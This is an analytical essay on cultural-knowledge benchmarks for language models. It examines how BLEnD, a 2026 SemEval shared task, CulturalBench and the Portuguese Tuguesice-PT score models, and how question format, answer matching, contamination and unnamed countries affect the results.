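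Research on Arabic suggests this is a real problem. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators from five Arab regions rated the cultural appropriateness of model replies from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 cases with the most disagreement, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5, and attributed only a few of the ratings to error. Most often, the annotators disagreed about whether a good reply should take an explicitly Arab-Islamic position or give an even-handed account. Adding annotators would show how common each view is, but not which one is correct.

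Newer versions of the theory can handle some of this. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) builds on a model that allows a group to have several consensus answers. A benchmark could similarly keep separate keys for, say, Christian and Muslim Nigerians, but it would need far more than five annotators per country.

Five annotators per question may be too few. Romney and colleagues report good results with as few as four people on familiar subjects, but they calculate that it takes nine to settle 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence if average competence is 0.7. If every BLEnD question had one shared answer, 3.16 votes out of 5 would suggest a competence of about 0.63. The true figure is probably lower because annotators could give several answers.

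The comparison is a little unfair to BLEnD, because open questions provide more information than true-or-false ones. Two people guessing will often both say "true", but they are unlikely to invent the same street food. Romney and colleagues found that about five true-or-false questions matched the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question. Five careful annotators are probably enough for questions like the one about Christmas in Britain, but no number of annotators would be enough for questions like the one about hot and cold remedies.

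BLEnD counts all votes equally and doesn't include a consensus analysis. One would have been possible in the eight places where the same five people answered everything, since their answers give ten pairs to compare. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to study language models, calculating how much of the agreement a single consensus explains. The method can't work on one question at a time, as *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes. It needs each person's answers to many questions, but BLEnD's published files give only the total votes for each answer.

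### Results in 2024

Myung and colleagues ran each short-answer question with two prompts, one that only asked the question and one that also told the model to act as a person from the country, and averaged the scores. Models averaged 79.2% on questions about the United States, 69.1% for Spain in Spanish, 50.8% for Iran in Persian, 21.2% for Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12.2% for Ethiopia in Amharic. These models are now several generations old. The table gives the percentage of correct short answers for two of the strongest.

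| Country or region | GPT-4, local language | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local language | Claude 3 Opus, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| South Korea | 81.0 | 69.7 | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Spain | 79.0 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 61.3 |
| Iran | 73.0 | 65.5 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| Azerbaijan | 62.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| West Java | 55.8 | 55.7 | 56.6 | 50.8 |
| North Korea | 49.3 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 42.0 |
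| Assam | 49.1 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9 | 37.7 | 46.4 | 35.0 |
| Ethiopia | 25.9 | 46.0 | 35.4 | 40.8 |

BLEnD's best-known result is the 57-point gap between GPT-4's scores for the United States and Ethiopia. Much of the gap comes from GPT-4's weak Amharic, because it shrinks to 37 points when the questions about Ethiopia are in English. The language effect is larger for GPT-3.5, which got 3.7% of the Ethiopian questions right in Amharic and 40.0% in English, so its Amharic score greatly understates its knowledge of Ethiopia.

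The researchers concluded that models do better in the local language when it has a lot of digital text, as Spanish and Chinese do, and better in English when the local language is a low-resource one, such as Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic. This pattern held on average but was already weaker for the strongest models. Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language in 13 of the 14 places where that language is not English, all except Ethiopia.

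The scoring may also favour local languages. South Korean annotators named *tteokbokki* as a street food, which the paper translates as "stir-fried rice cakes". A model that answers "tteokbokki" in English is right but gets no credit unless the reviewers also listed the Korean name. This could partly explain why GPT-4 did 11 points worse in English than in Spanish on questions about Spain, even though its English was excellent.

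The two Koreas show that a language can be well resourced while one of the cultures that use it isn't. Tested in Korean on both countries, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Little of what North Koreans write reaches the open internet, so it isn't surprising that models know less about the country. But the answer key for North Korea is also one of the weakest, because most of its annotators had spent over half their lives elsewhere and may remember customs that have since changed.

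Companies outside the West seem to have given their models some local knowledge. Qwen 1.5 14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 76.8% on China, almost the same as GPT-4's 77.3%, but it trailed GPT-4 by 22 points on Spain.

Models did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. Myung and colleagues suggest that food and leisure are more subjective. That fits food, where annotators agreed least, but not holidays, where they agreed about as much as on work (3.12 votes against 3.15). Another possible explanation is that working hours and school systems are more alike around the world than festivals are, so a general answer is more often correct.

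Multiple-choice scores were higher. GPT-4's ranged from 94.2% for the United Kingdom to 66.5% for Ethiopia. Across countries, average scores in the two formats correlated at 0.93 or higher, so the models did best on largely the same cultures in both.

### What native speakers thought of the wrong answers

For each country, the researchers also had native speakers review 120 of GPT-4's short answers that the program had marked wrong. The reviewers gave one point to an answer that was valid for the general population, half a point to one that made sense only in some contexts, and nothing to an incorrect one.

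| Country or region | Points earned by "wrong" answers (%) | Stereotypical (%) | Nonsensical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 82.5 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| United States | 66.7 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Indonesia | 60.0 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| Assam | 45.8 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| West Java | 44.6 | 21.7 | 38.3 |
| Northern Nigeria | 36.3 | 2.5 | 18.3 |
| Ethiopia | 27.9 | 48.3 | 24.2 |

The points are the most important result here, though the paper discusses them only briefly. On average across the 16 countries, answers the program had marked wrong earned 52% of the available points. If the 120 answers were typical, giving GPT-4 these points would raise its score from 83% to about 97% for the United Kingdom, from 83% to 94% for the United States and from 26% to 47% for Ethiopia. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia would fall from 57 points to about 48.

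These corrected scores are probably too high, because it is easier to accept a suggested answer than to think of it, and nobody rechecked the answers that the program had marked right. But they suggest that many of GPT-4's "mistakes" about Britain and America were reasonable answers that none of the five annotators happened to give. The ranking of countries looks much more reliable than the scores.

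The reviewers called 48% of the rejected answers about Ethiopia stereotypical. Most stereotypical answers were about food or festivals, where GPT-4 tended to name something traditional whether or not it suited the question. For West Java, it often answered questions about food with *seblak*, one of the region's most famous dishes, which is spicy.

GPT-4 also made errors that a simple score doesn't show. It described South Korean customs when asked about North Korea, and 18% of the rejected North Korean answers contained words used only in South Korea. It sometimes answered Azerbaijani questions in Turkish, and it named a nonexistent "Ruslan Cfrov" as Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player.

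The review covered only rejected answers, so it can't show how often stereotypes earned GPT-4 a point. They must sometimes earn one, because an answer needs only one annotator's vote to count as correct. One of the five Indonesian annotators named *seblak* as a popular street food, so a model that answers *seblak* to every question about Indonesian food will get that one right.

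## The 2026 BLEnD shared task: how format and scoring change the result

BLEnD covers the same customs in two question formats, so researchers can use it to measure how much a model's score depends on the format and the marking. The best data come from *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition in a long-running series of workshops where research teams test their systems on shared problems. It used a version of BLEnD extended from 16 language-culture pairs to 33. The new pairs include Irish, Basque, Tagalog, Swedish and four languages of Singapore.

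The organisers mostly translated the original questions or swapped in the new country's name, and recruited at least five local speakers to answer each set. Teams could use the questions only for evaluation, not to train a model or as solved examples in a prompt. More than 140 participants registered, and 62 teams sent in final answers for a short-answer track, a multiple-choice track or both.

For comparison, the organisers ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with simple instructions. On the new sets it averaged 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on multiple choice. Qwen3, a Chinese model, averaged 52.0% and 89.6%.

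The teams' more elaborate systems improved little on GPT-4.1's scores. The top-ranked short-answer team, king001, used the newer GPT-5.2 with passages retrieved from a collection of documents about each region, and it also averaged 59.5%. GUIR, a team from Georgetown University, had three copies of a model debate doubtful answers and won the multiple-choice track with 94.8%. Changing the format shifted GPT-4.1's score by 33 points, far more than any ranked team improved on it.

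### Where the 33 points come from

The short-answer average covers 31 sets of questions, 15 in English and 16 in other languages, while the multiple-choice average covers 14 places in English only. These differences in language and coverage explain almost none of the gap between the two averages, since GPT-4.1's English short answers about the same 14 places average 59.6%. Language did affect the scores for individual places. GPT-4.1 scored 41.0% on Ireland in Irish and 60.0% in English, but it did better in the local language for several other places, and the differences cancel out.

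Guessing explains a little. With four options, the correction used for BertaQA becomes *k* = (4*p* − 1)/3, which lowers 92.7% to about 90.3%.

The choice of questions accounts for part of the remaining difference of about 31 points. BLEnD's multiple-choice test leaves out questions with no typical answer. For the new sets, native speakers also checked every item and flagged any with a second correct option.

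The distractors make the multiple-choice test easier too, because they are other countries' answers.

The rest comes from the scorer, which rejects some correct short answers. Nobody has separated these three effects by asking a model the same questions with and without the options and having people mark the replies. But some measurements of the scorer's mistakes suggest that the scorer accounts for a large part of the gap.

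### Whether the two formats rank countries alike

A gap of 33 points would matter less if both formats ranked countries in the same order, and in the original BLEnD they nearly did. The correlation was 0.93, and it rose to 0.98 when Myung and colleagues averaged over all the models and used only the English short answers. A correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so it can be this high even if one test is much easier than the other.

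The agreement looks weaker on the new sets. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores for 11 of the new places, in percent.

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.0 | 72.0 | 90.3 |
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Ecuador | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Ireland | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Sweden | 61.6 | 59.0 | 92.4 |
| Egypt | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
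| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 61.4 | 54.4 | 89.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

Across these places, the English short-answer and multiple-choice scores have a correlation of only about 0.47. Morocco is last in both, but Australia is first on short answers and eighth on multiple choice. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice distractors include answers from similar countries, and an Australian custom is harder to tell from a British one than a Bulgarian custom is from a Japanese one.

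The figure of 0.47 is imprecise because it comes from only 11 places and one model. The original countries also differed much more, from the United States to Ethiopia, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two the same way. The formats probably agree on which cultures a model knows very well or very badly, but multiple-choice scores of 99% for Bulgaria and 90% for Australia are poor evidence that GPT-4.1 knows more about Bulgaria.

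The multiple-choice test also misses weaknesses in the local language. GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% on it for Ireland but gave accepted answers to only 41% of the short-answer questions in Irish.

### Exact match and the croissant

The short-answer track scores replies by exact match, after lemmatisation or similar preparation for languages that need it. The organisers considered scoring by similarity of meaning but decided against it, because a reply can be close in meaning to the stored answer and still be wrong about the culture. In their example, "a croissant" and "bread" mean similar things, but if people in a place typically eat croissants for breakfast, "bread" misses the cultural detail being tested.

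In the answer keys, reviewers merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" separate. They also listed other names for the same thing, such as *duren* and *buah duren* for durian, which should keep many correct answers from being marked wrong.

GUIR had people grade its system's short answers in Persian, and they scored it 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* doesn't report how many answers they graded, so the margin of error is unknown.

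A related paper from Georgetown has more detail. Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, tested 15 models on BLEnD's Persian questions and describe why correct replies fail to match:

- Formal and colloquial Persian spell many words differently. "Bread" is *nan* in formal writing and *nun* in everyday speech.
- Writers can join or separate parts of a word, so one verb form has several accepted spellings.
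- The number six can be a Persian digit, a Latin digit, the word *shesh* or the colloquial *shish*, and a time can be in figures or words.
- Some letters have an Arabic and a Persian version that look alike to a reader but not to a program.

A program can fix most of these by converting everything to one form. Replies that name the right thing in different words are harder to score, so the researchers tried two scorers that compare meaning. One used GPT-5 as a judge, and the other used an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding scorer accepted a reply if its similarity to an accepted answer was above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum.

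The table shows how much the percentage of correct answers depends on the scorer.

| Model | Exact match | Model judge | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.6 | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.3 | 31.1 | 73.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 25.0 | 23.5 | 72.0 |

The three scorers' results differ by 5 to 13 points for the top four models, but for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the similarity score is almost three times as high as the other two. If that figure is right, the similarity scorer must have accepted many wrong answers, as the organisers had feared.

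The figure may not be right, though. Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested the models on two other sets of Persian questions, and in 29 of the 30 results the similarity score is exactly 5 points above the judge's, to three decimal places. Two separate scorers would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. The similarity scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. GPT-5's 79.493% on a set of 592 questions would mean 470.6 correct answers. The judge's scores do correspond to whole numbers, so the problem seems to be with the similarity scores.

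To see which scorer was more accurate, three members of the research team marked 70 of GPT-5's replies to BLEnD questions. The similarity scorer agreed with the majority of the markers 95.1% of the time, and the judge 82.4%. The judge was usually too strict when it disagreed with them, rejecting nine replies that they accepted and accepting three that they rejected.

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that similarity works better than a judge for Persian, but their test is too small and too easy to settle the question. People marked more than 85% of the replies "correct", so a scorer that accepted every reply would have agreed with them about as often as the judge did. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, is 0.38 for similarity and 0.24 for the judge, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages imply that similarity was compared with people on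 61 replies and the judge on 68. GPT-5's replies are also mostly good, so they are a poor test of whether a scorer can catch bad ones.

Human labels support the claim that exact match is too strict. The three annotators accepted more than 85% of GPT-5's replies in the sample, while exact match accepted 73.2% of them on the whole set. The annotators agreed with one another only 80% to 86% of the time, so no scorer could match all of them.

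The size of the error also depends on the answer key. BLEnD's Persian key accepts an average of 3.7 answers per question, usually one or two words long. One of the other Persian sets uses questions based on short stories, such as which drum someone is playing at a New Year celebration. Each question has a single stored answer, averaging three words. On that set, GPT-5 scored 45.9% by exact match and 74.5% according to the judge, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 39.4% and 60.3%. GPT-5 was the judge, which may have raised its own score a little but can't have helped Claude in the same way. A benchmark with one long stored answer per question seems to need something better than exact match far more than BLEnD does.

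If the 18 points from the Persian test applied everywhere, GPT-4.1's English short-answer score for the 14 places would rise from about 60% to 78%. In the original BLEnD review, native speakers gave GPT-4's rejected answers about half the available points, and the same rate would raise GPT-4.1's score to about 81%. The scorer could therefore account for 18 to 21 of the 33 points, leaving 10 to 13 for clearer questions and easier distractors. Both rough estimates are probably a little high, since people readily accept suggested answers, and neither comes from the new sets.

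### Perfect scores on the public questions

The original BLEnD questions and answers have been online since 2024, and some systems did suspiciously well on them. On questions about China, the team king001 scored 100% in both Chinese and English. On questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, it scored 97.8%, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%. Another team, qinchihongye, had nearly identical scores to king001.

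Such results can't come from cultural knowledge alone, since even a well-informed person from China would give some good answers that aren't in the key. On the old sets, king001's scores in English and in the local language were also within a point of each other for every country. On the new sets, it scored 47.8% on Morocco in English and 32.0% in Arabic.

The organisers think developers may have trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the public version of BLEnD. That is plausible, but king001's system also looked up documents, and those may have contained the published answers or text based on them. The results don't show which happened. It seems less likely that recent models in general memorised the answers, because most teams show no such jump. For example, GUIR's short-answer system averaged about 57% on the old sets and 54% on the new ones.

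The multiple-choice results show a subtler version of the problem. On the old sets, GPT-4.1 scored 87.9% and GUIR's system scored 98.5%, eliminating 88% of GPT-4.1's errors. On the new sets, it eliminated only 29%. Other factors, such as different kinds of remaining errors, could explain some of the difference, but contamination would produce the same pattern.

The organisers responded by ranking teams on the new sets and moving the old results to an appendix. Averaged over all the short-answer sets, king001 scored 78.8%, 23 points ahead of the next ranked team. But on the new sets alone, it led the next ranked team by only 4.4 points and tied with GPT-4.1. The solution is temporary because the organisers have released their data, and models trained from now on may have seen the new answers too.

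### CulturalBench: one question or four judgements

The shared task can't isolate the effect of format, because its two tracks use different selections of questions. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) came closer by testing 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions in two versions, both in English. People wrote the questions from their own experience, with help from an AI model, and tried to make them hard enough that another model would get them wrong. One question was what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Five people from each place then checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those for which at least four chose the same answer.

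In the easy version, a model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it sees each option separately, judges whether that option is a true or false answer to the question, and gets a point only if all four judgements are right. Random guessing scores 25% on average in the easy version and about 6% (0.5⁴) in the hard one.

OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one. The weakest, Aya 8B, scored 28.7% on the hard version. Chiu and colleagues give a human score of 92.4% for both. Much stronger models have come out since, so the size of the drop between versions is now more interesting than the scores.

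Blind guessing explains hardly any of the drop. Correcting for it lowers o1's easy score to about 86% and its hard score to about 59%, so the gap is still 27 points.

The researchers suspected that models were using shortcuts. To test one, they ignored the question and used an embedding model to pick the option closest in meaning to the country's name. This got 40.4% of the easy questions right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. A model could score some points by choosing "chopsticks" whenever the country is China.

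This shortcut is a weakness of multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't fully explain o1's result. If o1 knew 59% of the answers and used the shortcut for the rest, it would score about 75%, but it scored 89.6%. It probably had partial knowledge of many of the other questions, enough to recognise the best of four options but not to judge each option on its own.

The shortcut may work even better on BLEnD, because its distractors come from other countries and so should be further from the name of the country in the question. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* doesn't report a test of this, though one team, Pinetree, instructed its models not to choose an option just because it shared words with the question.

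### Problems with true-or-false questions

Chiu and colleagues argue that the hard version measures cultural knowledge more accurately. It does make guessing and shortcuts less useful, but it has its own problems.

Requiring four correct judgements per question turns a small error rate per judgement into a large one per question. If o1's mistakes on the four options were independent, its score of 61.4% would mean that it got 88.5% of single judgements right (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.614). The human score of 92.4% would mean 98% of single judgements were right. Under this assumption, o1 was wrong about roughly one statement in nine and people about one in 50. That difference is still large, but it seems smaller than 61% against 92%.

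The comparison also favours people. The annotators saw all four options together and could tick more than one, while the models judged each option alone. The paper's main text describes only the annotators whose votes decided the answer key, and they naturally agreed with it, since each answer needed four of their five votes.

True-or-false questions about customs also need a cutoff for how common a custom must be to count as true, which multiple-choice questions can avoid. The key's cutoff is four votes out of five, so an option that three of the five local people chose would presumably count as false. A model that called it true would get no credit for the question, although most of those people agreed with it.

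Some models also tend to answer yes. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) tested seven Persian models on 315 questions about customs and superstitions. Most recognised proper behaviour but failed to reject clear violations, and further training on Persian text made this worse. A model that answered "true" every time would fail every CulturalBench question with one right answer, regardless of its cultural knowledge. A low score in this format can therefore reflect a tendency to agree as well as a lack of knowledge.

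Questions with several right answers were especially hard. They make up only 142 of the 1,696 questions, including the one about the utensils Chinese people use. In the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several. The gap was 45.5 points for o1 and 6.1 for people. Chiu and colleagues think models tend to settle on the most typical answer, such as chopsticks, and reject other correct ones, such as spoons.

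That explanation fits the results, but these questions are too few to account for o1's overall drop. Given its total score and the gap between the two groups, o1 must have scored about 65% on questions with one right answer and 20% on the others. Even without the second group, its hard score would be far below 89.6%.

Testing in English may also affect the results. On East Asia, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 58.8% and GPT-4o scored 64.6%, and the researchers conclude that Chinese and European companies' models don't necessarily know more about their own regions. But in the original BLEnD, an earlier Qwen model did best on questions about China when Myung and colleagues asked them in Chinese. East Asia includes more than China, and the questions differ, but an English-only test could easily miss knowledge that a model has mainly in Chinese.

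### The order of the options

A model's choice can also depend on the order of the options. One team in the shared task, uir-cis-7, found this on BLEnD, although *SemEval-2026 Task 7* doesn't report the size of the effect. Order can affect model judges too. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured the first answer they saw by 15% to 20%.

A bias toward one option letter may have little effect on a model's average score. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers and always picks option A for the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it gets a quarter of the remaining questions right, the same as random guessing. The bias matters more if the key has too many As, or if researchers want to know which facts a model knows.

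One way to check for position bias is to ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and give a point only if the model picks it every time. A model that always picked A would score zero, and random guessing would earn a point on about one question in 256. This method keeps the options side by side, unlike CulturalBench's four true-or-false judgements, so nobody has to decide how common a custom must be before it counts as true.

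## Tuguesice-PT: questions that do not name the country

BLEnD's questions name the country they are about, and many of BertaQA's name a Basque village, band or athlete. Branco and colleagues object that these names indicate which culture to assume. People rarely add "in Spain" when they ask a chatbot about their own country, so a test that adds it can't show how the model would answer without it.

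Their own benchmark, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 short-answer questions about Portugal, written as if one Portuguese person were asking another. *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, which uses the benchmark in its ranking, gives two examples. One asks for the longest bridge and the other for the northernmost city in the country, and neither names Portugal.

Branco and colleagues use the question "What is the nuclear family?" to illustrate what a country label can hide. An AI assistant described two parents living with their children, and Branco and colleagues take this answer as a sign that the assistant is out of line with Chinese culture. The example is weak, because the English term means two parents living with their children. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give a better one in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what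 colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there.

They then tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with questions such as which of two names is more likely. Most models scored at least 10 points lower when the language was the only clue to the country than when the question was in English and began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". Part of that gap may come from the models' better English. But adding one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, removed much of the gap.

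That partly supports the objection to proper names. A model can tell from Julian Retegi's name that a BertaQA question is about the Basque Country, but it still has to know which of three Basque villages he comes from. Whether the name inflates the score depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge or the model's default assumption about which country the user means.

### The guidelines

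Branco and colleagues wrote 15 rules for their annotators, each with examples. Many of the rejected examples are questions the annotators had proposed. Several rules are standard for answer keys, such as requiring that an answer rest on information at least three years old. The table paraphrases examples for the rules that most affect what the test measures.

| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
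| The answer is a single item | What is the capital of stone soup? | What are our country's main tourist attractions? |
| Anyone raised in Portugal knows it | Who was the first king? | Who founded the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*? |
| The wording is European Portuguese | A question about a bus journey that says *autocarro* | The same question with the Brazilian *ônibus* |
| No mention of Portugal and no proper names | In what year was the republican revolution? | Which Portuguese city is the "Venice of Portugal"? |
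| Other Portuguese-speaking countries would give a different answer | When did the latest democratic regime begin? | What was the long 20th-century dictatorship called? |
| Ideally, chatbots get it wrong | In what year were the first legislative elections after the dictatorship? | Which athlete is known as the "black panther"? |

The question about the dictatorship presumably fails because Brazil also had a regime called the *Estado Novo*. The "black panther" is Eusébio, a footballer famous enough for any chatbot to identify.

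Even some of the accepted examples have problems. One asks who was finance minister during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Mário Centeno handed over to João Leão in June 2020, so both held the post. Another asks when the first legislative elections after the dictatorship took place. They were in 1976, but someone raised in Portugal could easily answer 1975, when the Portuguese voted freely for the assembly that wrote the constitution.

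The guidelines leave culture undefined so that the annotators' own choices show what Portuguese people see as theirs. Branco and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for collecting encyclopedic facts that a country's people don't think of as culture, such as the typical height of its apartment buildings. But Tuguesice-PT also includes encyclopedic facts, such as the year of the republican revolution and the longest bridge, since those fit a fixed answer key most easily.

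### Common knowledge that chatbots get wrong

Two of the rules seem to conflict. If everyone who grew up in Portugal knows a fact, it is probably in schoolbooks, newspapers and Wikipedia, so a model trained on the web should be able to answer a question about it.

One way to satisfy both rules is to look for things that people know but seldom write down, but leaving out the country is much easier. "Who was the first king?" is trivial for a Portuguese adult, and for almost any model that knows the question is about Portugal. A model that doesn't know this has to guess. Because the answer must differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries, a model that assumes the user is Brazilian should get every question wrong.

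The results suggest that most of the questions became difficult because they did not name the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, missed 210 of the 327 questions when given only the question. When the researchers also told it to assume Portuguese culture, it missed 73, about two-thirds fewer. Those 73 may include some real gaps in its knowledge, as well as faulty questions and marking errors.

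Branco and colleagues don't report giving the questions to any Portuguese people who hadn't worked on them, so there is no direct evidence that everyone knows the answers. Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, after a trial round in which the team discussed their proposals with them. Students that young may have a different idea of common knowledge from their grandparents, who lived through the dictatorship. Separate adjudicators removed duplicates and checked that each question followed the rules. A workshop poster by Branco, Silva and colleagues, *Beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, lists 1,054 proposed questions in 21 subject areas and says two adjudicators had reviewed 500 of them. If the final 327 all came from those 500, the adjudicators removed about a third of the questions they reviewed.

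### Seven models, with and without the country

For comparison, the researchers built a second test, BLEnD-PT, by machine-translating some of BLEnD's questions into Portuguese and revising them. The adjudicators of Tuguesice-PT supplied the answers. BLEnD-PT's 232 questions generally do name the country.

They then ran seven models on both tests. Two were Gervásio 70B and 8B, versions of Meta's Llama models that the University of Lisbon trained further for European Portuguese, and two were the original Llamas. The others were Gemini, Mistral's 24B model and Sabiá 7B, which was adapted for Brazilian Portuguese. Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone and once after an instruction to answer as someone born and raised in Portugal. The researchers call this instruction an "oracle" because it supplies information from outside the question. The table gives the percentage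 of correct answers.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
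| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

The instruction raised every model's score on Tuguesice-PT by at least 20 points, and Gemini's by 42. On BLEnD-PT it made little difference except for Sabiá, which gained 11 points.

Branco and colleagues conclude that their design better separates models specialised in a culture from models that aren't. When given only the question, Gervásio 70B beats Llama 70B by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT and by less than 2 on BLEnD-PT. They also argue that the lower scores leave more room for future models to improve, and that Gemini's unchanged score on BLEnD-PT shows that a conventional test can hide a lack of alignment.

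The unchanged score is less striking than they suggest, because BLEnD-PT's questions already name the country and telling the model again should make no difference. Tuguesice-PT does not leave more room for improvement as a test of knowledge either, since Gemini scored 77.7% on it with the instruction and only about 55% on BLEnD-PT. But the highest achievable score on BLEnD-PT may be low, because many of its questions are about typical habits and good answers can differ from the key.

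### What the 14-point gap measures

The gap between Gervásio 70B and Llama 70B is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gervásio got 130 questions right and Llama 84, a difference of 46. Even if the two models had no correct answers in common, which would make the difference as uncertain as possible, the paired test used for Bielik and Llama would give *z* = 46/√214, or about 3.1.

But the gap disappears when both models are told that the questions are about Portugal. Llama then answers eight more questions correctly than Gervásio, which is too few to show that it knows more. If Gervásio's extra training had taught it many facts about Portugal, it should still have been ahead. The training seems mostly to have changed which country the model answers about when a question doesn't name one.

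A simple formula separates the two effects. Let *k* be the share of questions a model gets right when it knows the country, and *d* the share of those for which it assumes Portugal without being told. Its score with only the question is then roughly

*s* = *k* × *d*

Dividing the first score in the table by the second gives an estimate of *d*, which is about 65% for Gervásio 70B, 46% for Gemini, 41% for Llama 70B and 27% for Mistral. If they had assumed Portugal as often as Gervásio did, Llama would have scored about 41%, slightly more than Gervásio, and Gemini about 51%. When the models are given only the question, Gervásio scores highest on Tuguesice-PT, although Gemini appears to know much more about Portugal.

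These estimates are rough because, besides naming a country, the instruction tells the model to use European grammar and vocabulary, which could help its wording match the key. It also states that the currency is the euro, which would answer any question about the currency. Sabiá's 11-point gain on BLEnD-PT suggests that an instruction can help even when the question already names Portugal, perhaps by getting the model to answer in a more suitable form.

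Another possibility is that Gervásio does know more but became worse at following instructions. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *P3B3*. They held 74 conversations with each model about everyday subjects, avoiding words that would reveal whether the user was Portuguese or Brazilian. A model judge then rated the replies from 0 for fully Brazilian Portuguese to 100 for fully European. When told to write European Portuguese, Gervásio 70B scored 75.2 and Llama 70B scored 67.8, so Gervásio followed that instruction at least as well.

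Without an instruction, Gervásio 70B scored 22.8 and Llama 70B scored 15.3, while the two 8B models scored 12.7 and 12.6. The pattern is similar on Tuguesice-PT, where further training clearly changed the larger model's default and barely changed the smaller one's. Both Gervásio models still wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese. AMALIA, which a different Portuguese project trained on European Portuguese from an earlier stage, scored 91.2. Running it on Tuguesice-PT would be a good test of how far scores on that benchmark depend on a model's default.

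On Tuguesice-PT, Gervásio 8B leads Llama 8B by only 1.5 points, or five questions, when the prompt contains only the question. Each score has a sampling margin of more than 3 points either way. The paired test would find a real difference only if Gervásio also got right every question that Llama got right, which is very unlikely. BLEnD-PT shows nearly the same gap, 1.3 points. The evidence for greater discriminative power therefore comes from one pair of models, and only when the prompt does not name the country.

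Gervásio's training helps explain the result. According to the University of Lisbon's model description page, *Gervásio 70B PTPT*, most of the training sets were translated from English into European Portuguese. The only material originally in Portuguese was a selection of Wikipedia articles on Portugal's history, society and culture. Llama's training data probably already included many of those articles, so they may have added few new facts but made Gervásio more likely to answer about Portugal when a question names no country.

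Conventional questions can separate specialised models from general ones when the specialised model has learned a lot. Further training on Basque raised Llama 3.1 70B's local score on BertaQA by 24 points, even though the questions contain many Basque names. The small gaps on BLEnD-PT may just mean that Gervásio and Llama have similar knowledge of Portugal.

### Whether the default is part of the culture

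Branco and colleagues could reply that a model's default assumption is what they want to measure. They define cultural aptitude broadly, as the ability to know, acknowledge, handle and respect what a group regards as its culture. When two people in Porto mention "the capital", both know they mean Lisbon. Someone who had to ask, or who said Brasília, would seem like an outsider however many facts they knew about Portugal. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* uses this question to make the argument. Any capable model can name the capital of Portugal, but the question has to leave out the country to show which capital a model assumes.

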